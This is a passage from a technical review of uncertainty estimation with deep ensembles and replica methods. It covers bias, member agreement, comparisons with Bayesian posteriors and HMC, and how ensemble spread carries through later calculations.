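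Even the remaining 0.0033 is probably too high an estimate of the data variability. Averaging five networks still leaves a fifth of the procedural variance, here about 0.0019, which makes the subsets' averages differ more than the data alone would. Jiménez and colleagues do not mention correcting for this. If they didn't, more than half of the apparent data variability came from chance in training.

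In the artificial problem, procedural and data variability both shrank as the dataset grew. Adding data will therefore usually narrow the spread between runs that differ only in their seed, even though that spread does not measure data variability directly. This spread also narrowed where the networks still predicted the curve incorrectly.

### Errors that all members share

Variance measures how far predictions scatter around their own average, so it cannot reveal an error in that average. Jiménez and colleagues argue that a full account of epistemic uncertainty must include this error, the bias, because better knowledge would reduce it. Regularisation makes the problem worse because it brings the networks' predictions closer together and can move them all away from the truth.

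When the networks have variance outputs, the predicted noise variance includes part of the bias. Suppose that at some input a network's predicted mean is wrong by b and the true noise variance is σ². The squared distance between the measurements and the predicted mean then averages b² + σ². The negative log-likelihood is lowest when the variance output equals that sum, so the network cannot separate the error in its mean from the noise.

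For example, suppose the true mean is 20, the noise variance is 1, and regularisation has flattened a peak so that four members predict 16.8, 17.0, 17.0 and 17.2. These predictions average 17.0 and have a variance of 0.02, so the ensemble's epistemic standard deviation is 0.14. If each member's variance output settles at b² + σ², its squared bias plus the noise variance, the four outputs are 11.24, 10, 10 and 8.84, which average 10.02. The ensemble's predicted uncertainty is therefore almost all noise, with a standard deviation of 3.2, whereas the true noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the ensemble's average is wrong by 3.

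A 95% interval for new measurements, computed from the total variance, runs from 10.8 to 23.2 and would contain more than 99.9% of them. The interval for the mean, computed from the spread, runs from 16.7 to 17.3 and does not contain 20. The wrong split can also lead to a wrong decision, because someone who believes the uncertainty is noise has no reason to collect more data or relax the regularisation.

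A bias can increase the variance that the networks predict only if it makes their predictions differ from the training data. If an instrument always reads too low, the networks learn the low readings, so both the predicted variance and the spread between runs stay small.

In the artificial problem, the deep ensemble's average deviation from the true curve was 0.147 with 100 examples and 0.100 with 500. The corresponding standard deviations between members were about 0.08 and 0.06. Jiménez and colleagues found that, across the methods they tested, bias was often larger than the epistemic estimate and largely uncorrelated with it. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Treating the estimates as lower bounds is sensible for ensembles but not for every method, since two of the Bayesian approximations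 they compared overestimated the reference variance by a factor of 50 or more.

Physicists draw a related distinction between statistical errors, which shrink with more data, and systematic errors, which do not. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) classes procedural and data variability as statistical. Better optimisation or ensembling reduces procedural variability, and more data reduces data variability. The paper classes bias as systematic, along with the error from using a network under conditions unlike those of its training data. Reducing bias requires a more flexible model or better assumptions, and dealing with changed conditions usually requires new data or recalibration.

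### When members agree too much

Seed-only ensembles depend on different random starts leading to different predictions, but in some kinds of network the predictions hardly differ. Graph neural networks work on data made of linked points, such as the atoms of a molecule or the sensors on a road network. In the most common type, each layer updates each point using information from its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained five-member ensembles of this type on eight datasets, including citation networks, molecules and traffic speeds. They repeated the main comparison ten times.

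One study of graph datasets measured how much more probability an ensemble gave to the correct answers than a single network did. In computer vision, the gain is typically around 20%. On the study's datasets, it was below 1% for classification and usually about 5% for predicting quantities, with a best case of about 14%. Ensembles of ten members did no better than ensembles of five.

Most of this small gain came from more accurate predictions. On two of the three main regression datasets, Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's average prediction but replaced its variance with that of one randomly chosen member, and almost all of the improvement remained. The members had learned nearly the same function with different weights. Averaging their weights, which should work if the networks are alike internally, generally produced a worse network.

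Small disagreement between runs is not a problem if the predictions are accurate and the remaining error is noise. On the traffic data, however, it was misleading. The ensemble predicted speeds with a typical error of 13.6, compared with 16.4 for a constant guess. But it was so overconfident that its negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 2.39, compared with 1.37 for the constant guess with a fixed uncertainty. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the measured points, scored 0.98.

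Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to smoothness. All members fit the same training points, so they nearly agree there. If their predictions also change little from one point to its neighbours, they cannot drift far apart in between. For networks that fit the training points exactly, the sum of the members' variances over all points obeys

total variance ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

Here ρ is a limit on the average roughness of the members' predictions, measured by the squared differences between linked points. E_min is the least roughness a prediction can have while fitting the training points, and λ is small when some points are poorly connected to them. A low ρ allows little disagreement between members. But the bound does not cover how training proceeds, and a Bayesian version of the network gave much better uncertainty estimates on the traffic data, so smoothness cannot be the whole explanation.

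Very wide networks can also agree too much. For classification, researchers usually measure disagreement by mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Mutual information is zero when all members give the same probabilities. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ten-member ensembles to recognise handwritten digits and made the networks up to 128 times as wide. The average mutual information fell from 0.040 to 0.010, while accuracy stayed at around 98%. On pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data, it fell from 0.228 to 0.110.

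Kirsch suggests that a wide network already acts like an ensemble, with many internal parts whose outputs it averages. An ensemble of such networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and averages over large groups differ little from each other, for the same reason that procedural variance falls as 1/m. To test this, Kirsch used masks to extract ten smaller networks from one wide network. Their mutual information on the digits was 0.015, compared with 0.010 for ten separately trained wide networks. Kirsch regards this as consistent with the idea but not as proof of it.

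The link Kirsch draws to the theory of infinitely wide networks looks less secure. Kirsch says such networks all reach the same function whatever their starting weights, which would eliminate disagreement between them. But the formula that Huang and colleagues derive from the same theory still contains the starting function s, so in their setting some disagreement remains at any width.

### Whether the spread still ranks inputs

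For many purposes, how the spread ranks cases matters more than its size. Someone who sends the most doubtful tenth of cases to a human expert needs only to know which cases those are. In Kirsch's digit experiment, the widest networks were slightly better than the narrowest at telling clothes from digits by mutual information, even though the mutual information values had collapsed. But Fellaji and Pennerath, whose digit experiment Kirsch repeated, found that wider networks were significantly worse at this kind of detection on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

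Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, make the fullest case for seed-only ensembles. They created many versions of each dataset by giving the examples random weights, so that every network still saw every example. For three tasks they made 25 versions and trained 25 seeds on each, and for ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, they used 10 and 10. They then divided the mutual information into a part due to seeds and a part due to the reweighted data:

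| Task | Rank correlation of deep ensemble with seed part | Data part as a percentage of seed part | Deep ensemble as a percentage of seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.95 | 66% | 84% |
| News articles | 0.97 | 37% | 88% |
| ImageNet | 0.94 | 30% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 11% | 98% |

The part due to the random seed was larger than the part due to the choice of data in every task. Dividing the deep ensemble's figure by the sum of the two parts suggests that an ordinary deep ensemble captured roughly 88% of the total for CIFAR-10, 71% for ImageNet, 64% for the news articles and 51% for the skin lesions. The skin-lesion task had only 900 training images, which probably explains why the choice of data mattered most there. Many engineering datasets are about as small.

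The rank correlations are high, but they compare the deep ensemble only with the seed part of the variance, not with the total variance or the networks' actual errors. In the artificial problem of Jiménez and colleagues, procedural and data variability are strongly correlated, which makes it more plausible that the ranking also holds for the total variance. Neither result addresses bias that all the networks share. Jain and Bates's theory assumes that the network can represent the true relationship, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic. A seed-only ensemble can therefore rank inputs usefully by uncertainty and still assign low uncertainty to a wrong prediction.

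Some researchers make the members differ on purpose. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that disagreement between random starts mainly reflects sensitivity to the optimisation. They train one member on only the highest-loss half of each batch, another on the whole batch, and the rest on fractions in between. The high-loss examples represent conditions that might become more common after training. This ensemble detected unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary deep ensemble. Its disagreement is harder to interpret as the variance of repeated training, because the amount of disagreement depends partly on how much of each batch the user chooses to leave out.

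### Whether one larger network would do

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) questioned whether disagreement between ensemble members adds information that a single network lacks. They trained 13 kinds of image classifier and tested them on familiar images and on images from other sources. As expected, ensemble members disagreed more about the unfamiliar images. But among images about which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the amount of disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. The extra disagreement therefore added almost no information beyond the networks' own probabilities.

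Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network of similar accuracy. Both had a Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer) of 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on unfamiliar ones. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images, and the correlation between their gains was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on unfamiliar ones. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, since training one large network that performs as well is not always easy.

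Their argument is weaker for ensembles like the one in the reactor study. A classifier outputs probabilities, so even a single network represents some uncertainty. A network trained on squared error outputs only a predicted value, and a larger network still gives no estimate of how uncertain that value is.

Since then, work on language models has reopened the comparison between ensembles and single larger models for accuracy, though not for the quality of uncertainty estimates. The answer depends on whether data or computation is scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* kept the data fixed and used fitted curves to estimate the loss with unlimited computation. The estimated loss levelled off at 3.43 as a single model grew, and at 3.34 as more models with 300 million parameters each were added to an ensemble. An ensemble of three such models was enough to get below 3.43.

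A single large model usually does better than an ensemble when data are plentiful and computation is limited. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares ensembles with larger single models that take the same computation to train. Computation grows with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so training four models takes as much computation as training one model with twice the parameters on twice the text. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model. However, as models grow, the spread between runs accounts for a growing share of the loss that could still be removed. If this trend continues, the fitted curves predict that ensembles will eventually have the lower loss.

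*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) compares ensembles with single networks in a simplified model of training on repeated data. Let P be the size at which a network can just fit its training data exactly. The paper proves that an ensemble of five networks of size P/2 reaches a lower loss than any single network of size between P/2 and P, even if the single network's training is stopped at the best moment. With networks of size P/3, 14 are enough. The theorem does not cover single networks larger than P.

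## Whether repeated training samples a Bayesian posterior

Each independent training run draws its final weights from a distribution q(θ) that the training procedure defines. If q(θ) were the posterior p(θ | D), repeated training would be a form of Bayesian inference that takes little compute, and people often treat ensembles that way.

The posterior depends only on the prior, the assumed noise and the data. The distribution q(θ) also depends on the length of training, the step size, how the weights are initialized and whether all members are trained on the same data. Training for twice as many epochs can change q(θ) but not the posterior, so the two can match only for particular training procedures.

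The spread of an ensemble can differ greatly from that of the posterior, even in a model with one parameter. Suppose 25 measurements of a constant θ each have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The least-squares fit is their average. With a flat prior, which favours no value of θ over another, the posterior is a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 1/√25 = 0.2. Every training run ends at the same average wherever it starts, so a seed-only ensemble has no spread. But if each run adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every original measurement, the fitted values have a standard deviation of 0.2 and match the posterior exactly.

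### Adding noise to the data and refitting

Particle physicists call this the Monte Carlo replica method. They use it to determine parton distribution functions, which describe how the quarks and gluons inside a proton share its momentum. Each function gives the abundance of one kind of particle at every momentum fraction x. The NNPDF collaboration represents these functions with neural networks, and *Propagating data noise through the fit* (Costantini, 2026) traces the method to early work on such networks.

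A physicist makes a replica of the measured data by adding random noise with the same size and correlations as the measurement errors. The physicist fits the model to the replica, then repeats the process with fresh noise. The fits do not depend on each other, so they can run in parallel, unlike the steps of the MCMC walk in the reactor study.

For a linear model, the fitted parameters are exact draws from the posterior. Let the model's predictions be Jθ, where J is a fixed matrix with linearly independent columns, and let the measurements D have independent Gaussian errors with variance σ². The least-squares fit to the replica D + η is

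θ̂ = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ(D + η) = θ* + (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀη

where θ* is the fit to the original data. The noise η has covariance σ²I, so θ̂ is Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance

(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ(σ²I)J(JᵀJ)⁻¹ = σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹

With a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−‖D − Jθ‖²/2σ²). The squared misfit splits into a constant and a quadratic term:

‖D − Jθ‖² = ‖D − Jθ*‖² + (θ − θ*)ᵀJᵀJ(θ − θ*)

The posterior is therefore also Gaussian, with the same mean θ* and covariance σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹. If the errors are correlated or differ in size, the result still holds as long as the fit weights the data by the inverse of the error covariance.

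With other priors, the replicas do not match the posterior even for linear models. Many training programs add a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², that pulls the weights towards zero, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with variance σ²/λ. In a model with one parameter, JᵀJ is a single number, a, that measures how strongly the data constrain that parameter. The replica variance is σ²a/(a + λ)², whereas the posterior variance is σ²/(a + λ). When the data and the prior carry equal weight (a = λ), the replicas have half the posterior variance. When the data carry no information about the parameter (a = 0), the replicas do not vary, although the posterior is as wide as the prior.

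Pulling each replica towards its own random draw from the prior, instead of towards zero, adds λσ²/(a + λ)² to the replica variance and makes it equal to the posterior variance. Randomised prior functions, which Costantini describes as closely related to the replica method, use the same idea for neural networks.

Holding back validation data increases the spread instead. If each run in the example of 25 measurements trained on a different random three-quarters of its replica, the standard deviation would rise from 0.2 to about 0.26. Part of the increase comes from using fewer measurements, and part from choosing different ones in each run. *A critical study of the Monte Carlo replica method* (Costantini, Madigan and colleagues, 2024) found the same kind of inflation when each replica had its own split and training stopped early. The inflation was systematic for a linear model, but for a nonlinear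 one the split made some uncertainties larger and others smaller, and also shifted the central values.

### Nonlinear models and the circle example

Neural networks are not linear in their weights, so the replica method no longer has to match the posterior. Costantini's 2026 paper derives the size of the difference when the noise is small. Let T(θ) be the model's predictions and J the matrix of their slopes at the best fit. For data point a, let r_a be the residual, the prediction minus the measurement, and let H_a be the matrix of second derivatives of the prediction. The curvature of the squared-error loss at the best fit is

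A = JᵀJ + Σ r_a H_a

The sum is the residual-weighted Hessian. It is zero if the model is linear or fits every point exactly. When a little noise η shifts the data, the best fit moves by A⁻¹Jᵀη, so the covariance of the replicas is

σ²A⁻¹JᵀJA⁻¹

With a flat prior, the Gaussian that matches the posterior's curvature at its peak has covariance σ²A⁻¹. Subtracting this from the replica covariance gives

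−σ²A⁻¹(Σ r_a H_a)A⁻¹

The replicas can therefore be too spread out or too close together, depending on the sign of the residual-weighted Hessian.

Costantini illustrates this with a model whose predictions lie on a circle. The only parameter is an angle θ, and the model predicts the point at that angle on a circle of radius t. The data consist of one measured point at distance d from the centre. The best fit is the angle of the measured point as seen from the centre, and the formulas give standard deviations of

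σ/d for the replicas and σ/√(td) for the posterior

Take a radius of 1 and noise of 0.1 in each direction:

| Distance of the data from the centre | Standard deviation of the replicas | Standard deviation of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The replicas are points scattered around the measurement. A sideways shift of 0.1 changes a replica's angle much more near the centre of the circle than far from it. The posterior instead depends on how quickly the distance from the measured point to the point on the circle at angle θ grows as θ changes.

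The large discrepancies in the table occur only where the model fits badly. A point at distance 0.5 is five noise standard deviations from the circle and a point at distance 2 is ten, so an analyst would reject the model for either point. A point at distance 0.9 is an ordinary measurement, one noise standard deviation from the circle, and there the two standard deviations being compared differ by only about 5%.

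Fits to different replicas can also give the same parameter value. Suppose a model predicts θ² and the measurement is −0.3 with noise of 0.1. No value of θ gives a negative prediction, so the best fit to any negative replica is θ = 0. About 99.9% of the replicas are negative, so the ensemble has almost no spread, whereas the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.13.

Costantini and colleagues found such spikes when they fitted 25 coefficients, which describe possible departures from the Standard Model of particle physics, to 175 measurements involving top quarks. The replica method gave a much narrower range than a Bayesian sampler for one coefficient and significantly wider ranges for some others. The software's developers have since deprecated its replica option, warning that it is reliable only for linear fits.

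### Toy fits of the proton

The same 2024 study compared the two methods on simplified proton fits. It represented three parton distributions by their values at 12 points each, joined by straight lines, rather than by a neural network. Predictions for deep inelastic scattering, in which a particle such as an electron strikes a proton, were therefore linear in the model's 36 parameters. Predictions for collisions between two protons were quadratic, because each one multiplies two parton distributions.

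With 2,968 artificial measurements of deep inelastic scattering, the replicas agreed almost perfectly with both the exact posterior and a numerical sample from it. With 1,027 artificial proton–proton measurements, the replica uncertainty was far too small at low x. It was about 90% smaller than the Bayesian uncertainty in the worst case, for gluons at x = 0.00055. Combining the two kinds of data reduced the worst underestimate to about 60%, again for gluons at low x. At middle and high x, the methods agreed well.

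These errors probably arose because the data constrained the low-x gluons so weakly that the noise moved the fit beyond the range where the small-noise formula applies. A poor fit cannot explain them, because Costantini and colleagues generated the data from a curve of the same form as their model. The likely cause is consistent with their suggestion that the valence distribution, which counts quarks minus antiquarks, agreed well because the data constrained it tightly. A quadratic function is nearly a straight line over a short enough range. For ensembles of networks, the replica method is therefore most doubtful where the data constrain the fit least. Costantini and colleagues stress that nobody knows how large the disagreement is in a realistic proton fit.

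Starting values also caused trouble in the proton–proton case, where fits from different starts ended in different local minima, some with losses that looked acceptable. The researchers ran seven sets of fits and kept the replicas with the lowest loss. Costantini's 2026 derivation avoids this difficulty by giving every replica the same starting weights, so these weights only determine which minimum the fits explore. The formula therefore leaves out the spread between members that start from different weights. It also requires an isolated minimum, whereas a network with more weights than data points usually has valleys of equally good solutions.

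### Random starts in very wide networks

For very wide networks, theory gives exactly the part of a seed-only ensemble's spread that comes from its random starts. Huang and colleagues' formula for a fully trained network with starting function s comes from this theory:

h(x) = s(x) + k(x) · (y − s(X))

Here X and y are the training inputs and labels. The coefficients are k(x) = Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹, where Θ is the neural tangent kernel:

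Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The gradients are with respect to the weights. The kernel measures how much a training step that changes the output at x′ also changes the output at x. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel is the same for every random start and stays constant during training.

Before training, the outputs of such a network are jointly Gaussian, with mean zero and a covariance K(x, x′) that depends on the architecture. The trained function is linear in s, so its mean and variance over random starts are

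mean = k(x) · y

variance = K(x, x) − 2k(x)K(X, x) + k(x)K(X, X)k(x)ᵀ

A Bayesian calculation for the same network gives a different variance. If the distribution of starting weights is the prior, an infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process with covariance K. Its posterior variance, for labels without noise, is

K(x, x) − K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹K(X, x)

The tangent kernel does not appear, because the posterior does not depend on gradient descent. There is also a Gaussian process that has Θ as its covariance, with posterior variance

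Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹Θ(X, x)

*Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues, 2025) uses this last expression as the variance of an infinite ensemble and trains a single network to estimate it. The expression comes from work by He and colleagues, who added a suitable random function to each member's initial function so that the covariance of the initial functions equals Θ. Replacing K by Θ in the ensemble formula then gives the Gaussian-process expression. Ordinary deep ensembles don't include this added function, so the expression does not describe their variance.

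The three variances can differ considerably. Suppose there is one training input X and one test input x, K is 1 at each input and 0.8 between them, and Θ is 2 at each input and 1 between them. Then k(x) = 0.5, and the variance of a plain ensemble is 1 − 0.8 + 0.25 = 0.45. The posterior variance is 0.36 with K as the prior covariance and 1.5 with Θ. The ensemble's standard deviation of 0.67 is close to the K posterior's 0.6 but only about half of the Θ posterior's 1.22.

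At a training input, h(x) equals the training label whatever the random start. A fully trained seed-only ensemble of this kind therefore has no spread there, even if the label is noisy. Matching the posterior for noisy labels requires the same remedy as in the linear model. Each member needs freshly perturbed labels and a penalty on the distance from its own random start, as well as the added random function. The remedy carries over because, in the infinite-width limit, the network's output is linear in the changes to its weights.

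### Random starts and noisy data together

Networks of ordinary size follow this theory only partly. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway, 2025) tested it on the small networks that the NNPDF collaboration uses. Before training, the covariance between outputs agreed very well with the wide-network prediction. During training, the tangent kernel changed substantially for roughly the first 20,000 epochs and then became nearly constant.

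Once the kernel is constant, the result of further training is a sum of two parts:

f_t = U(t)f₀ + V(t)Y

Here f₀ is the function at the beginning of this stage, Y is the data, and U and V are matrices that depend on the kernel and the training time t. Each replica had its own random start and its own data noise, so the researchers could calculate how much of the variance came from each source. They did this for 100 networks trained on 248 synthetic measurements of one combination of quark distributions. By the end of training, the data noise usually contributed most of the variance. But when the networks received log x as an input alongside x, as they do in NNPDF's own fits, the random starts contributed most of the variance at small x, where there were no data, even after long training.

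*The proton structure one mode at a time* (Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway, 2026) then extended the analysis to eight parton distributions and 120 networks. The starts contributed about 10% of the variance near x = 0.1 for most of the distributions. Where there were no data, the starts and the noise usually contributed roughly equal amounts. The starts contributed the most, up to 80%, at lower values of x for T₃, a difference between quark distributions. That figure is less certain than the others because it comes from the formula with a constant kernel, and at small x the formula's uncertainty for T₃ differed significantly from the spread of the trained networks. The starts did not noticeably bias the average prediction.

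Chiefa and colleagues describe the untrained networks as samples from a prior and the trained ones as samples from a posterior. A simple case shows what would make this exact. During training with a constant kernel, the network learns different patterns at different speeds. Consider one such pattern. Let s² be the variance of its size across random starts, v the variance of its estimate from noisy data, and w the fraction of the start that remains when training stops. The fraction w falls exponentially from 1 towards 0, and the variance across the ensemble is

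w²s² + (1 − w)²v

If the distribution of random starts is the prior, Bayes' theorem gives a posterior variance of s²v/(s² + v). The ensemble has the same mean and variance as the posterior when w = v/(s² + v). If training stops before or after w reaches this value, the ensemble is more spread out than the posterior.

If s² is 1 and v is 4, for instance, the data constrain the pattern less than the prior does. The posterior variance is 0.8, and the ensemble matches it if training stops when 80% of the starting value remains. Training to the end gives a variance of 4, which is five times too large. If v is 0.25, the posterior variance is 0.2 and training to the end gives 0.25, so stopping late does little harm. Since patterns differ in how fast they are learned and how well the data determine them, a single stopping time generally cannot match the posterior variance for all of them.

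The 2026 analysis found the same effect. After 20,000 epochs, the networks had learned about 30 of roughly 106 patterns, which were enough to reconstruct the true distributions. When Chiefa and colleagues extended the formula to 10 million epochs, the remaining patterns brought in so much noise from the data that both the averages and the uncertainties became much worse. Early stopping therefore acts partly as a prior, although few people choose a stopping rule for that reason. These results come from synthetic data and plain gradient descent, without some of the physical constraints that NNPDF imposes in its fits.

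### Sampling weights and sampling predictions

An ensemble can give the right distribution of predictions without sampling the posterior over weights. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. With the tanh activation used in the proton networks, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron, and of its constant term, also leaves the function unchanged. The networks of the 2026 study have hidden layers of 25 and 20 neurons, so each function corresponds to at least

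25! × 20! × 2⁴⁵ ≈ 10⁵⁷

different settings of the weights. No ensemble could sample them all, and none needs to, since they all make the same predictions.

The reactor study shows that predictions can follow a posterior even when the network weights do not. Its Bayesian calculation, the MCMC walk over the reactor's parameters, took place before training began, and errors in training could only distort the result.

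Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, tested seed-only training at the level of functions. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training on small batches. They defined a function as the list of labels a network gives a fixed set of test images, such as 100 images with two possible labels. They trained networks from many random starts until each fitted the training data, and counted how often each function appeared. They also estimated each function's posterior probability, the chance that a network with random weights expresses that function, given that it labels the training data correctly.

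Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of training reaching a function was strongly correlated with the function's Bayesian posterior probability, over several orders of magnitude and across a range of architectures and datasets. Functions that random weights produce easily were also the ones that training found most often. This is good evidence that training from random starts samples functions in a roughly Bayesian way, but it does not show that an ensemble's error bars are right. The two probabilities could still differ severalfold for a particular function, and choices such as batch size and optimiser changed the probabilities. Mingard and colleagues also had to estimate the posterior with a Gaussian-process approximation. Two networks can assign the same labels with very different confidence, and this test would count them as the same function.

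### Comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A more direct test is to sample the posterior of a real network and compare its predictions with an ensemble's. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws the samples by treating the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape that is low where the posterior probability is high. The program gives the ball a random push, follows its path using gradients computed on the whole training set, and accepts or rejects the end point using a rule that corrects for errors in simulating the path. HMC moves much further per proposal than a random walk, but each proposal can require thousands of passes through the data.

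Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used 512 specialised processors to run HMC on modern networks. They compared cheaper methods with it in two ways. Agreement is the share of test images for which both methods choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images, so it is zero for identical predictions. The results for the CIFAR-10 photographs were:

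| Compared with HMC | Agreement | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Separate HMC run | 94.0% | 0.074 |

Even separate HMC runs differ somewhat, so the last row is a realistic target. Replacing one network with an ensemble closed about 70% of the gap to that target in agreement and 65% in total variation. The ensemble was about as close to HMC as a standard approximate sampler that adds noise to each training step, and closer than a common method that fits a normal distribution to each weight.

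However, both measures compare averaged predictions, so they do not test whether the ensemble's members disagree with each other as much as posterior samples do, which matters when the spread is used as an error bar. Averaging almost any set of varied, accurate networks makes the predicted probabilities less extreme, and this alone could bring them closer to HMC's. The HMC runs also explored the space of predictions better than the space of weights, which is another reason to compare methods by their predictions.

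A closer approximation to the posterior did not always give better predictions. HMC was slightly more accurate than the deep ensemble on ordinary test images, but considerably less robust on images corrupted by noise or blur. A posterior's usefulness depends on its prior and its assumptions about the data, and a simple Gaussian prior on the weights may poorly describe what people know about images.

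A network's posterior has many peaks. An ensemble typically has one member near each of several peaks, and because each member is a single point, the ensemble ignores the peaks' widths. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether accounting for these widths improves predictions. They replaced each member with an approximate posterior around its solution and compared the resulting ensembles with ordinary ones, over several datasets, architectures and approximation methods. Once the ensembles were large enough, the ordinary ones consistently did better on data like the training data. The ensembles with local posteriors did better on unfamiliar data. Errors in the approximate local posteriors may explain part of the result. Still, an ensemble that represents more of the posterior's structure will not necessarily predict better than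 one with more independently trained members.

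## Carrying the spread through to later calculations

A network's prediction is often an input to another calculation. A controller for the polystyrene reactor would use the predicted temperature to set the coolant flow, and a chemist might add up predictions for thousands of atoms to get the energy of a material. Running the later calculation once with each ensemble member gives M final results, whose distribution represents the uncertainty. Averaging the members' predictions first loses the shape of their distribution and any correlation between a member's errors at different inputs.

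### One calculation per member

Let yₘ be the prediction of member m and g the later calculation. Each member gives a result zₘ = g(yₘ), and the summary is

z̄ = (1/M) Σ zₘ and s_z² = (1/(M − 1)) Σ (zₘ − z̄)²

Kellner and Ceriotti (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles*, call this ensemble propagation. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard version of the same procedure. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), an international guide also published as JCGM 101, sets it out in six steps:

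1. Choose the number of trials, M.
2. Draw M sets of input values from probability distributions that describe what is known about the inputs. If the inputs depend on each other, draw them jointly.
3. Evaluate the calculation for each set.
4. Sort the M results.
5. Take their average as the estimate and their standard deviation as its standard uncertainty.
6. Read a coverage interval from the sorted results.

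With an ensemble, a trained member replaces each draw in step 2. If the calculation has other uncertain inputs, such as a measured flow rate, each member is paired with its own draw of them. For 100 sorted results, the symmetric 95% interval runs from the 3rd to the 98th. With ten members or fewer, the guide's counting rule gives no 95% interval, and its method is meant for far more trials than most ensembles have members.

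The guide assumes that the input distributions were chosen to represent real knowledge. An ensemble's interval has its stated coverage only if the distribution of trained networks also represents real knowledge.

Suppose three members predict 1, 2 and 3, and the later calculation squares the prediction. The squares are 1, 4 and 9, with a mean of 4.67 and a standard deviation of 4.04. Squaring the mean prediction instead gives 4. The difference, 0.67, is the variance of the predictions (with divisor M), because the mean of the squares always equals the square of the mean plus the variance.

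The better estimate depends on what the spread represents. If 1, 2 and 3 are equally plausible true values, the average of their squares, 4.67, is correct. But if the members differ only by chance in training and scatter around a true value of 2, the correct answer is 4, and random errors make the average of the squares too high. The square of the average prediction can therefore be the better estimate for a seed-only ensemble.

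A common shortcut replaces g by a straight line, so that s_z ≈ |g′(ȳ)| s_y. In the example, the slope at 2 is 4 and the spread of the predictions is 1, so the shortcut gives 4 instead of 4.04. It fails where the slope changes a lot across the spread. Predictions of −1, 0 and 1 have squares of 1, 0 and 1, but the slope at their mean, 0, is zero, so the shortcut gives an uncertainty of zero. *Errors that matter* (2026), which concerns networks that predict the energies of groups of atoms, recommends the straight-line method for simple results such as elastic constants but treats averages over a whole simulation differently.

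If the spread needs correcting, the correction should come before the later calculation. Kellner and Ceriotti do this by moving every member away from the average by the same factor:

yₘ → ȳ + α(yₘ − ȳ)

Here α² is the average, over held-out data, of the squared error divided by the squared spread. If errors are typically twice the spread, members at 9, 10 and 11 move to 8, 10 and 12, and the wider spread then passes through g as usual. On nine of ten benchmark datasets, ensembles of five networks trained separately on squared error, which are common in applied work, gave uncertainties that were less informative than assuming the same error everywhere. Rescaling improved these uncertainties greatly, but most were still less informative than that baseline. Rescaling also cannot remove a bias that the members share, because it does not change their average.

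### Errors that add up

Suppose each member is too high or too low by a constant amount over ten time steps, and these offsets have a standard deviation of s across members. Each member's total is wrong by ten times its offset, so the spread of the total is 10s. Keeping only the spread at each step and treating the steps as independent would give √10 s ≈ 3.2s, less than a third of the correct value. The same assumption overestimates the spread of the change between the first step and the last. The offset cancels, so the true spread is zero, but the independence formula gives √2 s.

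The general formula is

Var(Σ yₜ) = Σₜ Σᵤ Cov(yₜ, yᵤ)

If every pair of steps has a correlation of 0.5, the spread of the total is √55 s ≈ 7.4s. Computing the total separately for each ensemble member includes these covariances, so they don't need to be estimated.

The same issue arises with sums over atoms. The networks that Kellner and Ceriotti study give each atom a share of the total energy. Only the total has physical meaning, and the division between atoms is partly arbitrary, so an uncertainty for one atom's share means little by itself. Kellner and Ceriotti therefore add up the shares within each ensemble member and then take the spread of the totals. For the force on an atom, they calculate the slope of each member's energy and then take the spread of the slopes.

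The drawback is having to run M calculations. Kellner and Ceriotti reduce the computation needed for the predictions with a shallow ensemble, whose members share every layer except the last. Their 64-member ensemble needs about as much computation as a network with one more hidden layer. But sharing layers does not reduce the number of simulations if each member needs its own. *Errors that matter* puts the total computation for M members at about M + 1 times that of one simulation.

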